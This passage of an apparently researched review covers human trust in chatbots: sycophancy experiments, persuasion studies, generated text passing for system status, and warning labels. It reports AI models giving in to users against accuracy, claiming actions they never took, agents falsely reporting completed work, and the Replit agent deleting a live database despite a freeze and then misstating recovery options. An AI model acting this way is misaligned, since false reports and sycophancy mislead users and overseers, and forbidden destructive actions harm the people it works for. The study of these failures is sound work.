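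The rate of 60% is realistic for some tests. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research by Wang and colleagues in which statements such as "I believe the answer is X" led models to agree with wrong beliefs 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1% across seven model families. The rate also depends heavily on the test. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that GPT-5.4-mini abandoned a correct answer less than 10% of the time when a user suggested a wrong one, even when it was instructed to be sycophantic. Without those instructions, the same model ended up right on only 59.6% of questions when a simulated user kept arguing for the wrong answer over several turns.

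### One-sided questions

A leading question can have the same effect even if the model has no tendency to flatter. Someone who asks for the benefits of a supplement will get a list of benefits, even if the supplement does more harm than good. Batista and Griffiths describe work by Leung and Urminsky on search engines, where people often type "caffeine health risks" or "caffeine health benefits" instead of "caffeine health effects". People don't recognize these searches as biased, so the results appear to confirm what they thought.

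Leading questions are common in real conversations about health. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) found them in about 23% of messages asking about treatment. Typically, the user asks whether a particular drug will work for a condition rather than which drug would be best. Someone whose doctor has just prescribed the drug would naturally ask this, but when two clinicians reviewed 75 messages from people seeking treatment recommendations, one judged 26 inappropriate and the other 28.

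People also seem to ask a chatbot more one-sided questions than they ask a search engine. In *Generative Echo Chamber?* (Sharma, Liao and Xiao, 2024), 115 Americans researched a policy question, such as whether to forgive student debt, and wrote a short essay. Each person used either web search, a chatbot built on GPT-4, or the same chatbot with references. All three systems drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents. The percentage of a person's queries that leaned toward their existing view exceeded the percentage that leaned against it by an average of 1.5 percentage points for web search, 15.0 for the chatbot and 16.2 for the chatbot with references.

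Participants made three or four queries each, so the difference is about one extra one-sided query for every two people. Some of the difference may come from phrasing, because full sentences often have a slant that a few keywords, such as "sanctuary cities funding", lack.

The one-sided questions had mixed effects when the chatbot was neutral. Attitudes did not change significantly in any group, and the essays favored the writers' own side equally in all three groups. But when participants then read one new article on each side, chatbot users favored the article that matched their existing view more strongly than web search users did. The gap in agreement between the two articles was 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point scale for chatbot users and 0.8 for web search users.

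In a second experiment, with 223 people, Sharma and colleagues biased the chatbot toward or against each participant's view. The measure of one-sided querying was 42.9% with an agreeing chatbot, 15.6% with a neutral one and 12.3% with an opposing one. On a six-point scale, attitudes moved 0.27 points further in their original direction with the agreeing chatbot and not at all with the neutral one, but this difference was just short of statistical significance. The opposing chatbot made people's essays less one-sided but did not make their questions more balanced. The neutral group were the chatbot users from the first experiment, so the comparisons with it are not fully randomized.

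It is unclear whether advice about prompting would help. *Confirmation Bias in Human-AI Interactions* (Hinduja, Ebel and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary results showing strong confirmation bias in people's beliefs. Neither using AI nor guidance on how to prompt it changed this bias significantly.

### Do people examine welcome answers less?

Sharma and colleagues' participants noticed when the chatbot was biased against them but not when it was biased in their favor. On a scale where 3 meant neutral and higher numbers meant the chatbot favored their side, they rated the opposing chatbot 2.64, the neutral one 3.05 and the agreeing one 3.28. Only the opposing chatbot's rating differed significantly from the neutral one's. People who used the two neutral chatbots spent 117 seconds reading text that supported their view and 79 seconds reading text that opposed it. This suggests selective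 attention, but it doesn't show that they read supportive text less critically, and their questions may simply have produced more of it.

Two German studies compared the influence of readers' attitudes with that of a disclaimer. In October 2023, researchers asked 508 people to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen with nanoparticles. Participants then read a conversation in which a fictional chatbot called ChatAI gave correct information about it. One group also saw a disclaimer saying the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its answers might have quality problems.

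The disclaimer had no significant effect on how credible people found the information, but people who liked chatbots, or who approved of nanoparticles in sunscreen, found it more credible. The researchers reported effects as Cohen's f, which can be converted into a share of variance with

share = f² / (1 + f²)

After allowing for the other factors, attitudes toward chatbots accounted for about 21% of the variation in credibility ratings (f = 0.51), attitudes toward nanoparticles for about 10% (f = 0.33), and the disclaimer for 0.4% (f = 0.06). Attitudes were again strongly related to credibility in the second study, the comparison mentioned earlier in which 1,059 people found a scientist's information more credible than a chatbot's (5.38 versus 4.96 on a seven-point scale).

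These figures probably exaggerate the effect of prior attitudes. The researchers measured attitudes after participants had read the conversation, which ended by recommending sunscreen with nanoparticles. Some people may have approved of nanoparticles because they found the conversation credible, rather than the reverse. The disclaimer was also easy to miss. About 55% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered any information about the chatbot's sources, although excluding these participants did not change the result. Because the information was true, the studies can't show whether a favorable attitude makes people accept false claims or makes them worse at telling true from false.

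Park and colleagues found that agreeing with a model's moral verdict correlated strongly with trusting the model, but this result is ambiguous in a similar way. To test directly whether people scrutinize claims differently depending on their own views, researchers could show them errors that support their view and equally obvious errors that oppose it, then count how many of each they caught or looked up.

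### How sycophancy can mislead a careful reasoner

Batista and Griffiths used a guessing game based on a classic psychology experiment to test how sycophancy affects accuracy. They told 557 people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a hidden rule. In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received a new sequence from an AI. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people would guess something narrower, such as "numbers that go up by two".

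| How the AI chose new sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the user's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| However GPT-5.1 normally would | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With no special instructions, GPT-5.1 had much the same effect as an AI told to confirm people's guesses. People rarely found the rule, and they became slightly more confident in wrong answers. The AI could cause this without saying anything false. A user who guesses "numbers that go up by two" can't learn from 8-10-12 that her guess is too narrow, because the sequence fits both her guess and the real rule. More people dropped out when the sequences were random, but about 25% of that group found the rule even if every dropout is counted as a failure.

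The choice of examples did the harm, and flattery does not seem to have been the problem. In a fifth group, GPT-5.1 was instructed to praise the user's thinking, and 11.8% of people found the rule, about twice as many as with the ordinary version. A model could do the same harm without any praise if it illustrates the user's idea in order to be helpful. However, the game was abstract and had no stakes, and most people failed even with random sequences.

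Batista and Griffiths also prove that people can be misled this way without any bias of their own. Suppose that evidence about a sleep supplement points the right way 60% of the time. All users start out 50% sure that it works. Half of them tell the model they think it works, the other half say it doesn't, and the model gives each user a piece of evidence chosen as if she were right. A user who said it works will see favorable evidence 60% of the time, which raises her belief to 60%, and unfavorable evidence 40% of the time, which lowers it to 40%. Her average belief is then

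0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 40% = 52%

Users who said the supplement doesn't work end up, on average, 48% confident that it does. The average across all users is still 50%, whether or not the supplement works, so as a group they have learned nothing. But on average each user has moved toward the view she happened to state. If the model keeps supporting that view, she will eventually be almost certain of it.

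Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, simulated conversations of up to 100 rounds in which the user states a view in each round. They ran 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the simulated user became 99% sure of something false. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but it happened in half the conversations with one that always told users what they wanted to hear.

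Making the chatbot state only true facts reduced the problem but did not remove it. In the simulation, the chatbot chooses between two facts in each round, and each fact has a 60% chance of favoring the truth. A user who states the false view would receive a fact on her side 40% of the time from an impartial chatbot. A sycophantic one can give her such a fact whenever at least one of the two is on her side, which is

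1 − 0.6² = 64%

of the time. Everything it says is true, yet most of what she hears supports a falsehood.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. These users were misled much less often, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10% to 50% of its responses, they were still misled more often than with an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, the sycophancy became obvious and the users stopped believing the chatbot. The simulated users couldn't look anything up or ask a friend, so the results don't show how often real people would be misled.

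*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which people had developed delusional beliefs, and found that chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One chatbot told a user that an idea was the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Because the logs come from people who had developed delusional beliefs, they do not show how often sycophancy leads to such beliefs, or whether these people would have developed them without a chatbot.

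### Experiments on certainty and opinions

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic model made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Afterwards, people also rated themselves as more intelligent and more empathetic, thought the sycophantic responses were better, and were more willing to use the model again. According to PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average*, the researchers describe people as having a "blindness" to sycophancy. This fits the finding that Sharma and colleagues' participants did not notice a slant in their favor.

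*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found a similar effect in personal conflicts. The 11 models in the study affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people more convinced they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship.

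Greater certainty is not necessarily a mistake, because some of these people may have been right. Political opinions and quarrels often have no agreed answer for measuring accuracy, so tasks with a correct answer are more informative. The guessing game is one such task. Bo and colleagues studied another, a technical task, and Naveed and Fain summarize the study as showing that sycophantic help could keep novices from correcting their misconceptions.

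Naveed and Fain's own experiment found less effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss three policy proposals, including a four-day workweek, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The table also shows how often each version gave the right answer in a separate test in which a simulated user first argued for a wrong one.

| Instructions to the model | Right answers under pressure | Users changed their opinion rating | Users became less confident |
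|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| None | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Be supportive and gentle | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Put agreement before accuracy | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

The versions differed widely in how easily they gave in, but people changed their opinion ratings about equally often with each. Users were more likely to lose confidence with the accuracy-first version than with the ordinary one, which might mean that honest disagreement gives people useful doubts. But the most sycophantic version had the second-highest rate of lost confidence, at 9.7%, which is hard to explain if agreement protects people's confidence. Perhaps some users found its agreement too eager to be convincing, or the differences among the agreeable versions may be due to chance.

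People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the ordinary one (3.73 versus 4.26 out of 5). Naveed and Fain note that they did not vary agreement and tone separately, so users may have disliked how the model disagreed rather than the disagreement itself. Either way, a company that chose between these versions by user ratings would have picked the one that gave in to users more easily.

### Models also talk people out of their beliefs

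People don't accept only what they already believe, because models can change their minds. Costello and colleagues' conversations about conspiracy theories are one of many examples. PsyPost's *Just a few chats with a biased AI* describes another, in which people divided a budget among public services after talking with a politically biased model. Democrats who talked with a conservative model cut funding for education and gave more to veterans and public safety, while Republicans who talked with a liberal model moved money in the opposite direction.

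Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, measured how much people's confidence in a belief makes them resist changing it. Undergraduates answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong. In the first two experiments, with 123 and 128 students, the last conversation was about a question the student was unsure about (average confidence was a little over 20%). The model argued against the student's answer and persuaded them 79% of the time when students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and about 89% when they did not. It was no more persuasive when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one.

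In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. GPT-4.5 still persuaded 42% of the students to give up the right answer. When students saw only a one-line message that presented the wrong answer as correct, 17% switched, so the arguments accounted for much of the effect.

Strong beliefs also helped students tell good arguments from bad ones. The first conversations in the first two experiments covered questions that students felt confident about. When the model disagreed with them, it persuaded 84% of those who were wrong and 57% of those who were right (a signal-detection d′ of about 0.8). Students showed no such ability on questions where they were unsure. This fits the view that checking an answer against prior knowledge is partly a sensible test, though a weak one, since more than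 half of the students who were right still gave up their answer.

*Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) suggests that the strength of the belief also matters. Older people were more likely to reverse a judgment after reading a model's counterarguments if they had been less confident in it or had found the question harder. Their general trust in AI did not predict whether they changed their minds.

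Being sure of an answer seems to have roughly halved the chance of being persuaded by a false argument, from over 80% to 42%. The comparison is rough because the questions and students differed. Beliefs about physics puzzles are also probably easier to give up than beliefs about politics or religion.

In most of these experiments, though, the researchers had told the model to argue against the user or had given it an opposing bias. Naveed and Fain, and Batista and Griffiths, tested ordinary models, which tended to agree with the user or offer examples that fit the user's idea. If that is typical, prior beliefs may mislead people more by affecting whether they see counterarguments than by making them reject good ones. An experiment would miss that part of the effect if it gave people the same counterarguments regardless of what they asked, or measured only how credible they found an answer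 they had not requested.

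## Interfaces that mix generated text with system status

People also bring habits from ordinary software to chatbots. When a word processor shows "Saved", they believe it, and they are nearly always right to, because a programmer set that notice to appear only after the computer had stored the file. When a chatbot writes "I saved your file", the model has produced that sentence the same way it produces the rest of its text, by predicting a likely continuation of the conversation. The sentence can appear whether or not the software saved anything.

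The "Saved" notice reports system status, which is what the software has done or is doing. A language model alone only produces text, so developers connect it to tools, such as a search engine or a file manager, to let it act. The model writes a request in a set format, the surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads, and the model writes its reply. An agent is a model that works this way through many steps. Nothing guarantees that the model's reply will match the tool's result. The model may write "I saved your file" when it never made the request, when the request failed, or when it saved the wrong file.

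A false report of an action can also make a false claim more believable. If a model says "I searched three museum catalogs and found Empress Zhilian in all of them", the reader has a reason not to check. A chatbot gave the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* a similar assurance about the invented court decisions he cited.

### Where generated text can pass for status

| What the user sees | What produces it | What the user could check |
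|---|---|---|
| "I searched the web" or "I emailed her" | The model, whether or not a tool ran | The sent folder, or a log of tool use |
| "I can't undo this" or "I'll remind you on Friday" | The model, which may lack accurate information about the product | The product's documentation, or the feature itself |
| "Analyzing your request..." | Software reporting a real step, software on a timer, or the model | A record of the step, if the product keeps one |
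| A summary of the model's reasoning | Usually a model, working from a reasoning trace | Whether the steps make sense, but not whether they produced the answer |
| "94% confident" | The model writing a number, or software calculating one | How often past answers with that score were right, if the company publishes this |
| "Verified" | The model, a second model, or an ordinary software test | Which test ran, and on what |
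| An AI answer above search results | A model drawing on retrieved pages, in a position the search company chose | The linked pages and the results below |

Users often can't tell from a message's wording which process produced it. Software may display "Searching..." because a search has started, or it may display the message for three seconds before every answer, whether or not it searches. Reasoning summaries are similarly ambiguous. Participants in Palod and colleagues' experiment readily mistook an argument written afterwards for an account of how the AI had found its answer.

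### Actions that never happened

In April 2025, the nonprofit research lab Transluce published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues. They tested an early version of OpenAI's o3 that had no tool for running code and found that it often claimed to have run code. In one conversation, a user asked for a large random prime number. The model supplied one and said it had tested the number with a Python program. When the user pointed out that the number was not prime, the model blamed a copying error. In other conversations, it claimed to have used a laptop outside ChatGPT.

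The researchers suggested several possible causes. One is that the model could not see its own reasoning from earlier turns, so it had to make up an account when a user asked how it had reached an answer. Another is that developers had trained it with tools but the researchers tested it without them. OpenAI's system card, a safety document that accompanies a model's release, describes the released o3 as having web browsing and Python. "I ran this in Python" could therefore be true in one product and false in another that used the same model, and a user could not tell which from the sentence alone.

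Agents with working tools also report actions they did not take. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had to clean up a Gmail account. It used up its quota of queries and deleted nothing, then reported it had deleted all the eligible threads. The user could have opened the inbox and found the threads still there. In another test, a different model invented tool outputs and return numbers for an Amazon return. A return number looks like something only Amazon's software could issue, so a customer would have less reason to doubt it than a sentence saying the return had gone through.

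### The Replit incident

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, despite a freeze on changes. According to Lemkin's posts, which LatestLY reproduces, the agent then generated a message that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, was impossible because the agent had destroyed every version of the database. This was false, and the rollback worked.

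The Stack noted that Replit's quick-start guide said a rollback would reverse database changes. As in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the company had published the correct information, but the user received a different answer in conversation. In Replit's case, the false claim made the situation look worse than it was. If Lemkin had acted on it, he might have given up on data he could recover.

The agent also said that it had panicked. This claim was generated text too, and there was no more reason to believe it than the statement about the rollback. A log can show which command deleted a database and when, but not that panic was the cause.

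Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's claims about the database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced better rollbacks, a mode for planning without changing code, and automatic separation of test databases from live ones. These changes limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't help users tell an agent's statements about the system from the system's own messages. This is one case, known mainly from Lemkin's posts, so it shows that people can believe false reports but not how often they do.

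### How often agents misreport their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' final reports with records of what they had done. The researchers gave 12 models file-review tasks, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files would have fit in each model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. A file counted as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 774 of 1,140 runs (68%). Of the reports from those 774 runs, 53% falsely claimed a full review, 28% did not mention the gap and 20% disclosed it.

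These figures put a limit on how much a claim of a full review was worth. Agents opened every file in 366 runs and falsely claimed to have done so in 409. Even if all 366 complete reviews came with such a claim, the share of claims that were true would be only

366 / (366 + 409) = 47%

Ordinary work may not be this bad. The researchers designed demanding tasks, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce false reports.

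The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Agents that disclosed a gap missed 77%, but users could tell from their reports that the review was incomplete.

Reports from real work are also unreliable. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from conversations between developers and coding agents. They found that 162 of the reports (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim, and 100 of those contained more than one. The developers had volunteered their logs and worked on public code, so the rate may differ inside companies.

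Many of the false claims came with real work and real status messages. One agent reported that a website was "deployed and healthy" after a fix. A health check had passed, but on the older version, without the fix. Another agent reported "All clean" after a code-checking program printed "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." That line showed only that the check had run, and a later check found an error. In both cases the software's message was correct, but the agent claimed more than the message supported.

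The same problem occurs in personal-assistant tasks. Advani's *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated everyday apps, to test agents that announce when they have finished. The agents falsely reported success in 76% of their failures.

AI companies now track this behavior. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic's 2026 system cards include scores for "false completion claims", and that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the problems in coding. OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. In response, it trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still hid or denied the gap in 94% of their incomplete reviews. Nobody ran the same test on models without this training, so the result does not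 show whether the training helped.

These rates describe what agents write. None of the studies measured how often users believed a false report, or whether users would have believed it less if it had looked different from the software's own messages. The evidence on belief consists of cases such as Lemkin's and a design argument about the habits people learn from ordinary software.

### Delays and displayed "thinking"

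People can also take a pause before an answer as a sign of work. In Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, 240 Americans used GPT-4o for writing or advice. The software started each answer 2, 9 or 20 seconds after the request. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found the answers more useful after 9 seconds than after 2.

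The extra seconds did not change the answers, because the software was only holding back text that the model had begun to write. But 43 of the 140 people who noticed a delay took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Trust in the information did not differ significantly between the groups, so people can believe an answer was more carefully considered without trusting it more. The tasks had no clearly right or wrong answers, so the experiment could not show whether a delay makes people accept more errors.

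Text shown during the wait may have more effect. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhengquan Zhang and colleagues in which showing the message "Analyzing your request..." made a chatbot seem more transparent and trustworthy. They also cite Yike Shi and colleagues, who use "performative deliberation" to describe pauses and slowed output that simulate mental effort.

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested messages that described a chatbot's intentions. In the study, 234 people asked a chatbot for help with a habit and with a difficult feeling. Two of the three groups saw a "thinking" pane for five seconds before each answer. The messages in the pane promised emotional support to one group and expertise to the other, for example by saying that the chatbot would rely on "evidence-based strategies and insights from psychological studies". The researchers generated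 these messages separately and used the same instructions for the advice in every group, so the promise of expertise did not affect how the model produced its advice.

On a 100-point scale of "understanding and trust", the chatbot scored 71.6 with the expertise message and 61.7 with no pane. With the emotional message it scored 65.4, which was not significantly different from the score with no pane. One participant took a generated statement of intent as a report of where the advice came from, saying the displayed thoughts "affirmed that its information was based on what it considered reliable sources".

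The result is weaker evidence about trust than the scale's name suggests, because only one of the scale's four questions was about trust. The others were about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions. Ratings of competence did not differ significantly. The group without a pane also had no five-second wait, so the delay could explain some of the difference. Like the delay experiment, this one measured users' impressions, not whether they accepted false claims.

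### Scores and "verified" labels

A percentage or a badge looks even more like the output of a measurement. People respond to such figures even when they are meaningless, as Li and Aral found with approval ratings they had chosen at random. *When Does an Interpretation Count as Established?* (Jing, 2026) describes tests by Zhao and colleagues showing that "evidence" labels can also make a report look better organized without adding support for its claims.

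A label can still be useful if it is based on a good check. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, a program that uses an AI model to compare each claim in an agent's report with the record of the agent's work. They compared it with simply asking the same model to find unfaithful claims. The paper's figures imply that about a fifth of all the claims were false or unsupported. If a company put "verified" beside every claim that the checker did not flag, 3.3% of the "verified" claims would be false or unsupported with FaithDetector, compared with 9.8% with the simple request.

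Both badges would be informative, but one would leave three times as many errors as the other, and users could not see the difference. They might also misunderstand what the checker had verified. FaithDetector tests whether a report matches the record of the agent's work. If an agent reported that it had added a paragraph about the Hua Dynasty to a website, the claim could pass even though the paragraph was false.

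### AI answers above search results

Google often shows an AI answer, called an AI Overview, above its ordinary search results. People have long had some reason to treat a high position as a recommendation, because ranking software put the pages it rated best near the top. But an AI Overview is at the top because Google designed the page that way, so its position is weak evidence of its accuracy.

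In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a field experiment with 1,065 desktop Chrome users to measure how these answers affect what people click. According to PPC Land, showing an AI Overview reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8% and increased searches that ended without a click by 34.5%. Clicks on ads did not change, and users' experience of searching did not improve. The researchers wrote in ProMarket that the citations inside the overviews brought websites relatively little traffic.

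Opening a source is the main way to check an answer, so by reducing clicks, the overviews probably reduce how often people discover errors. Fewer clicks do not prove that people believed more falsehoods, because someone who sees the right answer at the top of the page has no need to click.

Even people who open the links often can't confirm the answer. The Decoder reports a test by the company Oumi in which 91% of Google's AI Overviews were correct when they used the Gemini 3 model. The linked pages did not fully support 56% of the correct answers, up from 37% with Gemini 2. About 40% of all the answers (0.91 × 0.44) were therefore both correct and fully supported. Google told TechRepublic, in *Google AI Overviews*, that the test had "serious holes", used a benchmark with errors, and did not reflect what people search for.

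Agarwal and Sen compared pages with and without an overview, so their results combine the effect of its position with the effect of having an answer at all. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to show the same text at the top of the page and further down, then test what people believe.

### Letting only the software report status

One remedy is to show status messages in a separate place where only the software can write. A strip below the conversation might read "Web search: not used. Files changed: none." Clicking it would open a log of every tool that ran, with the time and the result. If the model wrote that it had searched three museum catalogs, users could see from the strip that it had not. The separation also makes it harder for outsiders to fool users by planting fake system messages in text that the model reads.

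Some evidence links independent checks to more accurate reports. Advani found a false success rate of 3% in test settings where a separate process could verify the agent's actions, compared with 44% to 52% in settings without one. The tasks also differed between these settings, so verification may not explain the whole gap. The comparison covers only what agents report, not whether people would read a status strip or change their minds because of it.

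The strip would have drawbacks. The software would have to confirm that an action succeeded, not just that it was requested. To show "Email sent", for example, it would need confirmation from the mail server, and some outside services may not provide clear confirmation. A voice assistant can't reserve part of a screen, so it would need another way to mark real status messages, such as a distinctive sound.

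Long logs also take effort to read. Resolving a single disputed report took a median of 19 tool calls in Yang and colleagues' study, and few people would read a whole day's worth. If a model summarized the log, users would again be relying on generated text. Fixed templates that software fills in avoid this problem, but they can't explain anything the programmers did not anticipate.

A true status message can also make a false claim more convincing. "Web search: completed" shows that a search ran, but not that the results mentioned Emperor Xianmu. Users who learned to trust the strip might trust the answer above it too much, as readers may do when a claim has a real link that doesn't support it. The strip would work best if it reported only what the software did, such as which pages it opened, and avoided words such as "verified".

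Yang and colleagues propose putting the relevant record beside each claim in the agent's report. Next to "All clean", the user would see the line about 236 checked files and could notice that it doesn't show the files were free of errors. This takes more space than a strip, but it puts the evidence where the user is already reading. The researchers say the effect of their proposals on people's decisions is still untested.

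Software could also check reports against the log before users see them. A simple rule could catch "I searched the web" when no search had run. Catching a false "deployed and healthy" requires working out which version the health check tested, and a model doing this will make mistakes. FaithDetector missed 13% of the false or unsupported claims, and 9% of the claims it flagged were sound.

Given these trade-offs, it makes sense to start with actions where mistakes can be seriously harmful, such as payments, deletions and messages to other people. Recovery options should also be included. If Replit had shown Lemkin a list of restorable copies taken directly from its backup system, he would not have had to ask the agent whether his data was gone.

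## Warnings, prompts to check and how often people check

Companies cannot remove every false claim from a model's answers, so they often ask users to check them. ChatGPT, for example, has shown the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Whether people check probably depends mostly on how likely an error seems and how much effort checking takes.

Many people don't check even when it takes almost no effort. In Liao and Sundar's study, more than half of the people given an optional verification button did not use it, and participants in Ding and colleagues' study seldom looked at an answer's sources.

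### Why errors from better models pass more easily

Suppose a perfect check takes $1 worth of someone's time and can prevent a $10 loss. A sensible person would check every answer from a model that is wrong 20% of the time, but none from a model that is wrong 5% of the time, unless something about a particular answer made her doubt it.

A more accurate model can therefore make users more likely to accept each remaining error. If a model is wrong 20% of the time and users catch half of its errors, 10 out of every 100 answers mislead them. If a better model is wrong 5% of the time and users catch a tenth of its errors, 4.5 out of every 100 answers mislead them. The chance that users accept an error rises from 50% to 90%, but the number of answers that mislead them falls by more than half.

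The total can also rise. If the error rate fell only to 12% and users still caught a tenth of the errors, 10.8 answers in 100 would mislead them, slightly more than before. Users may also ask a better model more questions. Someone who goes from 100 questions to 250 would accept about 11 errors from the 5% model, compared with 10 from the old one.

Researchers who study automation use the word "complacency" for paying too little attention to a machine that usually works. A related term, "automation bias", means following a machine's wrong advice, such as by believing in the Hua Dynasty, or overlooking something because the machine did not mention it. Checking less as a model improves can be reasonable, but it is a mistake if people cut back by more than the fall in risk justifies, or fail to notice when they have moved on to questions the model handles badly.

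None of the experiments below varied a model's error rate to see how often people checked, so they do not show how quickly people become less watchful. In several, the AI was wrong about half the time. If participants notice this, they should be more watchful than people are in everyday use.

### General warnings

A general warning on every answer is easy to add, but it doesn't show which answers are wrong. If a model is wrong 5% of the time, 95% of the warnings appear beside correct answers. People may learn to ignore them, a problem known as alarm fatigue.

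Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested ChatGPT's own warning. They asked 186 medical students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three fictional patients. The students then read feedback, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they had not chosen. Students switched diagnoses 15.9% of the time when they saw a prominent warning and 15.3% when they didn't.

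The title overstates the evidence. The confidence interval for the warning's effect ranges from halving the odds of switching to more than doubling them. The students also gave ChatGPT's advice only about half the weight that people typically give advice in such experiments, which left little reliance for a warning to reduce. The researchers made every case ambiguous by including signs of both diagnoses, so the experiment could not test whether a warning helps people tell good advice from bad.

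Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fakes of Varying Shades* and found that a general warning helped. Their 419 participants each rated the accuracy of 18 answers from GPT-3.5 on a scale from 1 to 5. Six answers were true, six contained a small fabrication and six a large one. For example, one question was about the sun's color in space. The true answer was white, the small fabrication was pale violet, and the large one was neon green, supposedly a "closely guarded secret of space agencies". For about half of the participants, every answer came with a warning that it might contain inaccurate information.

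| Answer | Rating without warning | Rating with warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Small fabrication | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Large fabrication | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning lowered the ratings of false answers but not of true ones, so people told them apart slightly better. People who saw no warning rated the true answers 0.69 points above the small fabrications, and the warning raised this gap to 0.87. Perhaps the warning prompted people to use knowledge they already had, such as that the sun is not green. If so, it would help less with subjects they know nothing about, which for some readers would include Chinese dynasties. The researchers had also asked everyone to judge accuracy, and two-thirds of the answers were false, so participants had more reason than usual to take a warning seriously.

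In *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*, Spearing, Gile and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT to write a one-sided article in favor of trickle-down economics and tested a longer warning on its readers. In their first experiment, with 603 Americans, some participants read a 174-word passage before the article explaining why AI text can be biased or false. Others saw ChatGPT's short notice after the article.

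The passage lowered people's trust in AI-generated information, but it did not significantly reduce the article's influence on their answers to questions about the economy. The short notice had no significant effect on either trust or influence. In a second experiment, correcting the article's misleading content afterwards reduced its influence, but only the correction and the advance warning together eliminated it. A correction also requires someone to know what is wrong. There was no accurate article for comparison, so the results don't show whether these measures would also have reduced the influence of a reliable article.

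Blanchard and colleagues conclude that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Their review includes the studies by Kıyak and colleagues and Spearing and colleagues, but not the one by Nahar and colleagues, which provides the best evidence for such warnings. Adding that study would make the evidence more mixed but would not make the typical effect large.

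### Warnings about particular weaknesses

A warning can be more useful if it tells people where a model tends to fail. Suppose a model is wrong 5% of the time overall, but 32% of the time on a tenth of the questions and 2% of the time on the rest. With the $1 check and $10 loss from before, someone who knows only the overall rate should check nothing, but someone who also knows which questions have the higher error rate should check the answers to those. That would take 10 checks per 100 answers and catch 3.2 of the 5 errors.

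*Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested this idea with image and text classifiers rather than chatbots. The 225 participants each did one of three tasks, either spotting fake reviews, classifying satellite images or identifying birds. Each person judged 30 items, either alone, with an AI described as 90% accurate, or with the same AI plus notes on its weaknesses. The notes appeared on 10 items, from two groups on which the AI did much worse than usual, and stated its accuracy on that kind of item.

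The notes could make people more accurate in two ways. People corrected more of the AI's mistakes on items with notes, and they tended to rely on it more for the other items. This pattern reflects better judgment about where the AI is weak or strong, rather than general caution. People's ratings of their trust in the AI did not change significantly, so a trust survey would not have detected the benefit.

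The notes did not help everywhere. How much they helped depended on whether people had already noticed the AI's failures, and on whether they could give the right answer themselves once they knew the AI was probably wrong. The results for any one task are also uncertain, because there were only 25 people for each combination of task and condition.

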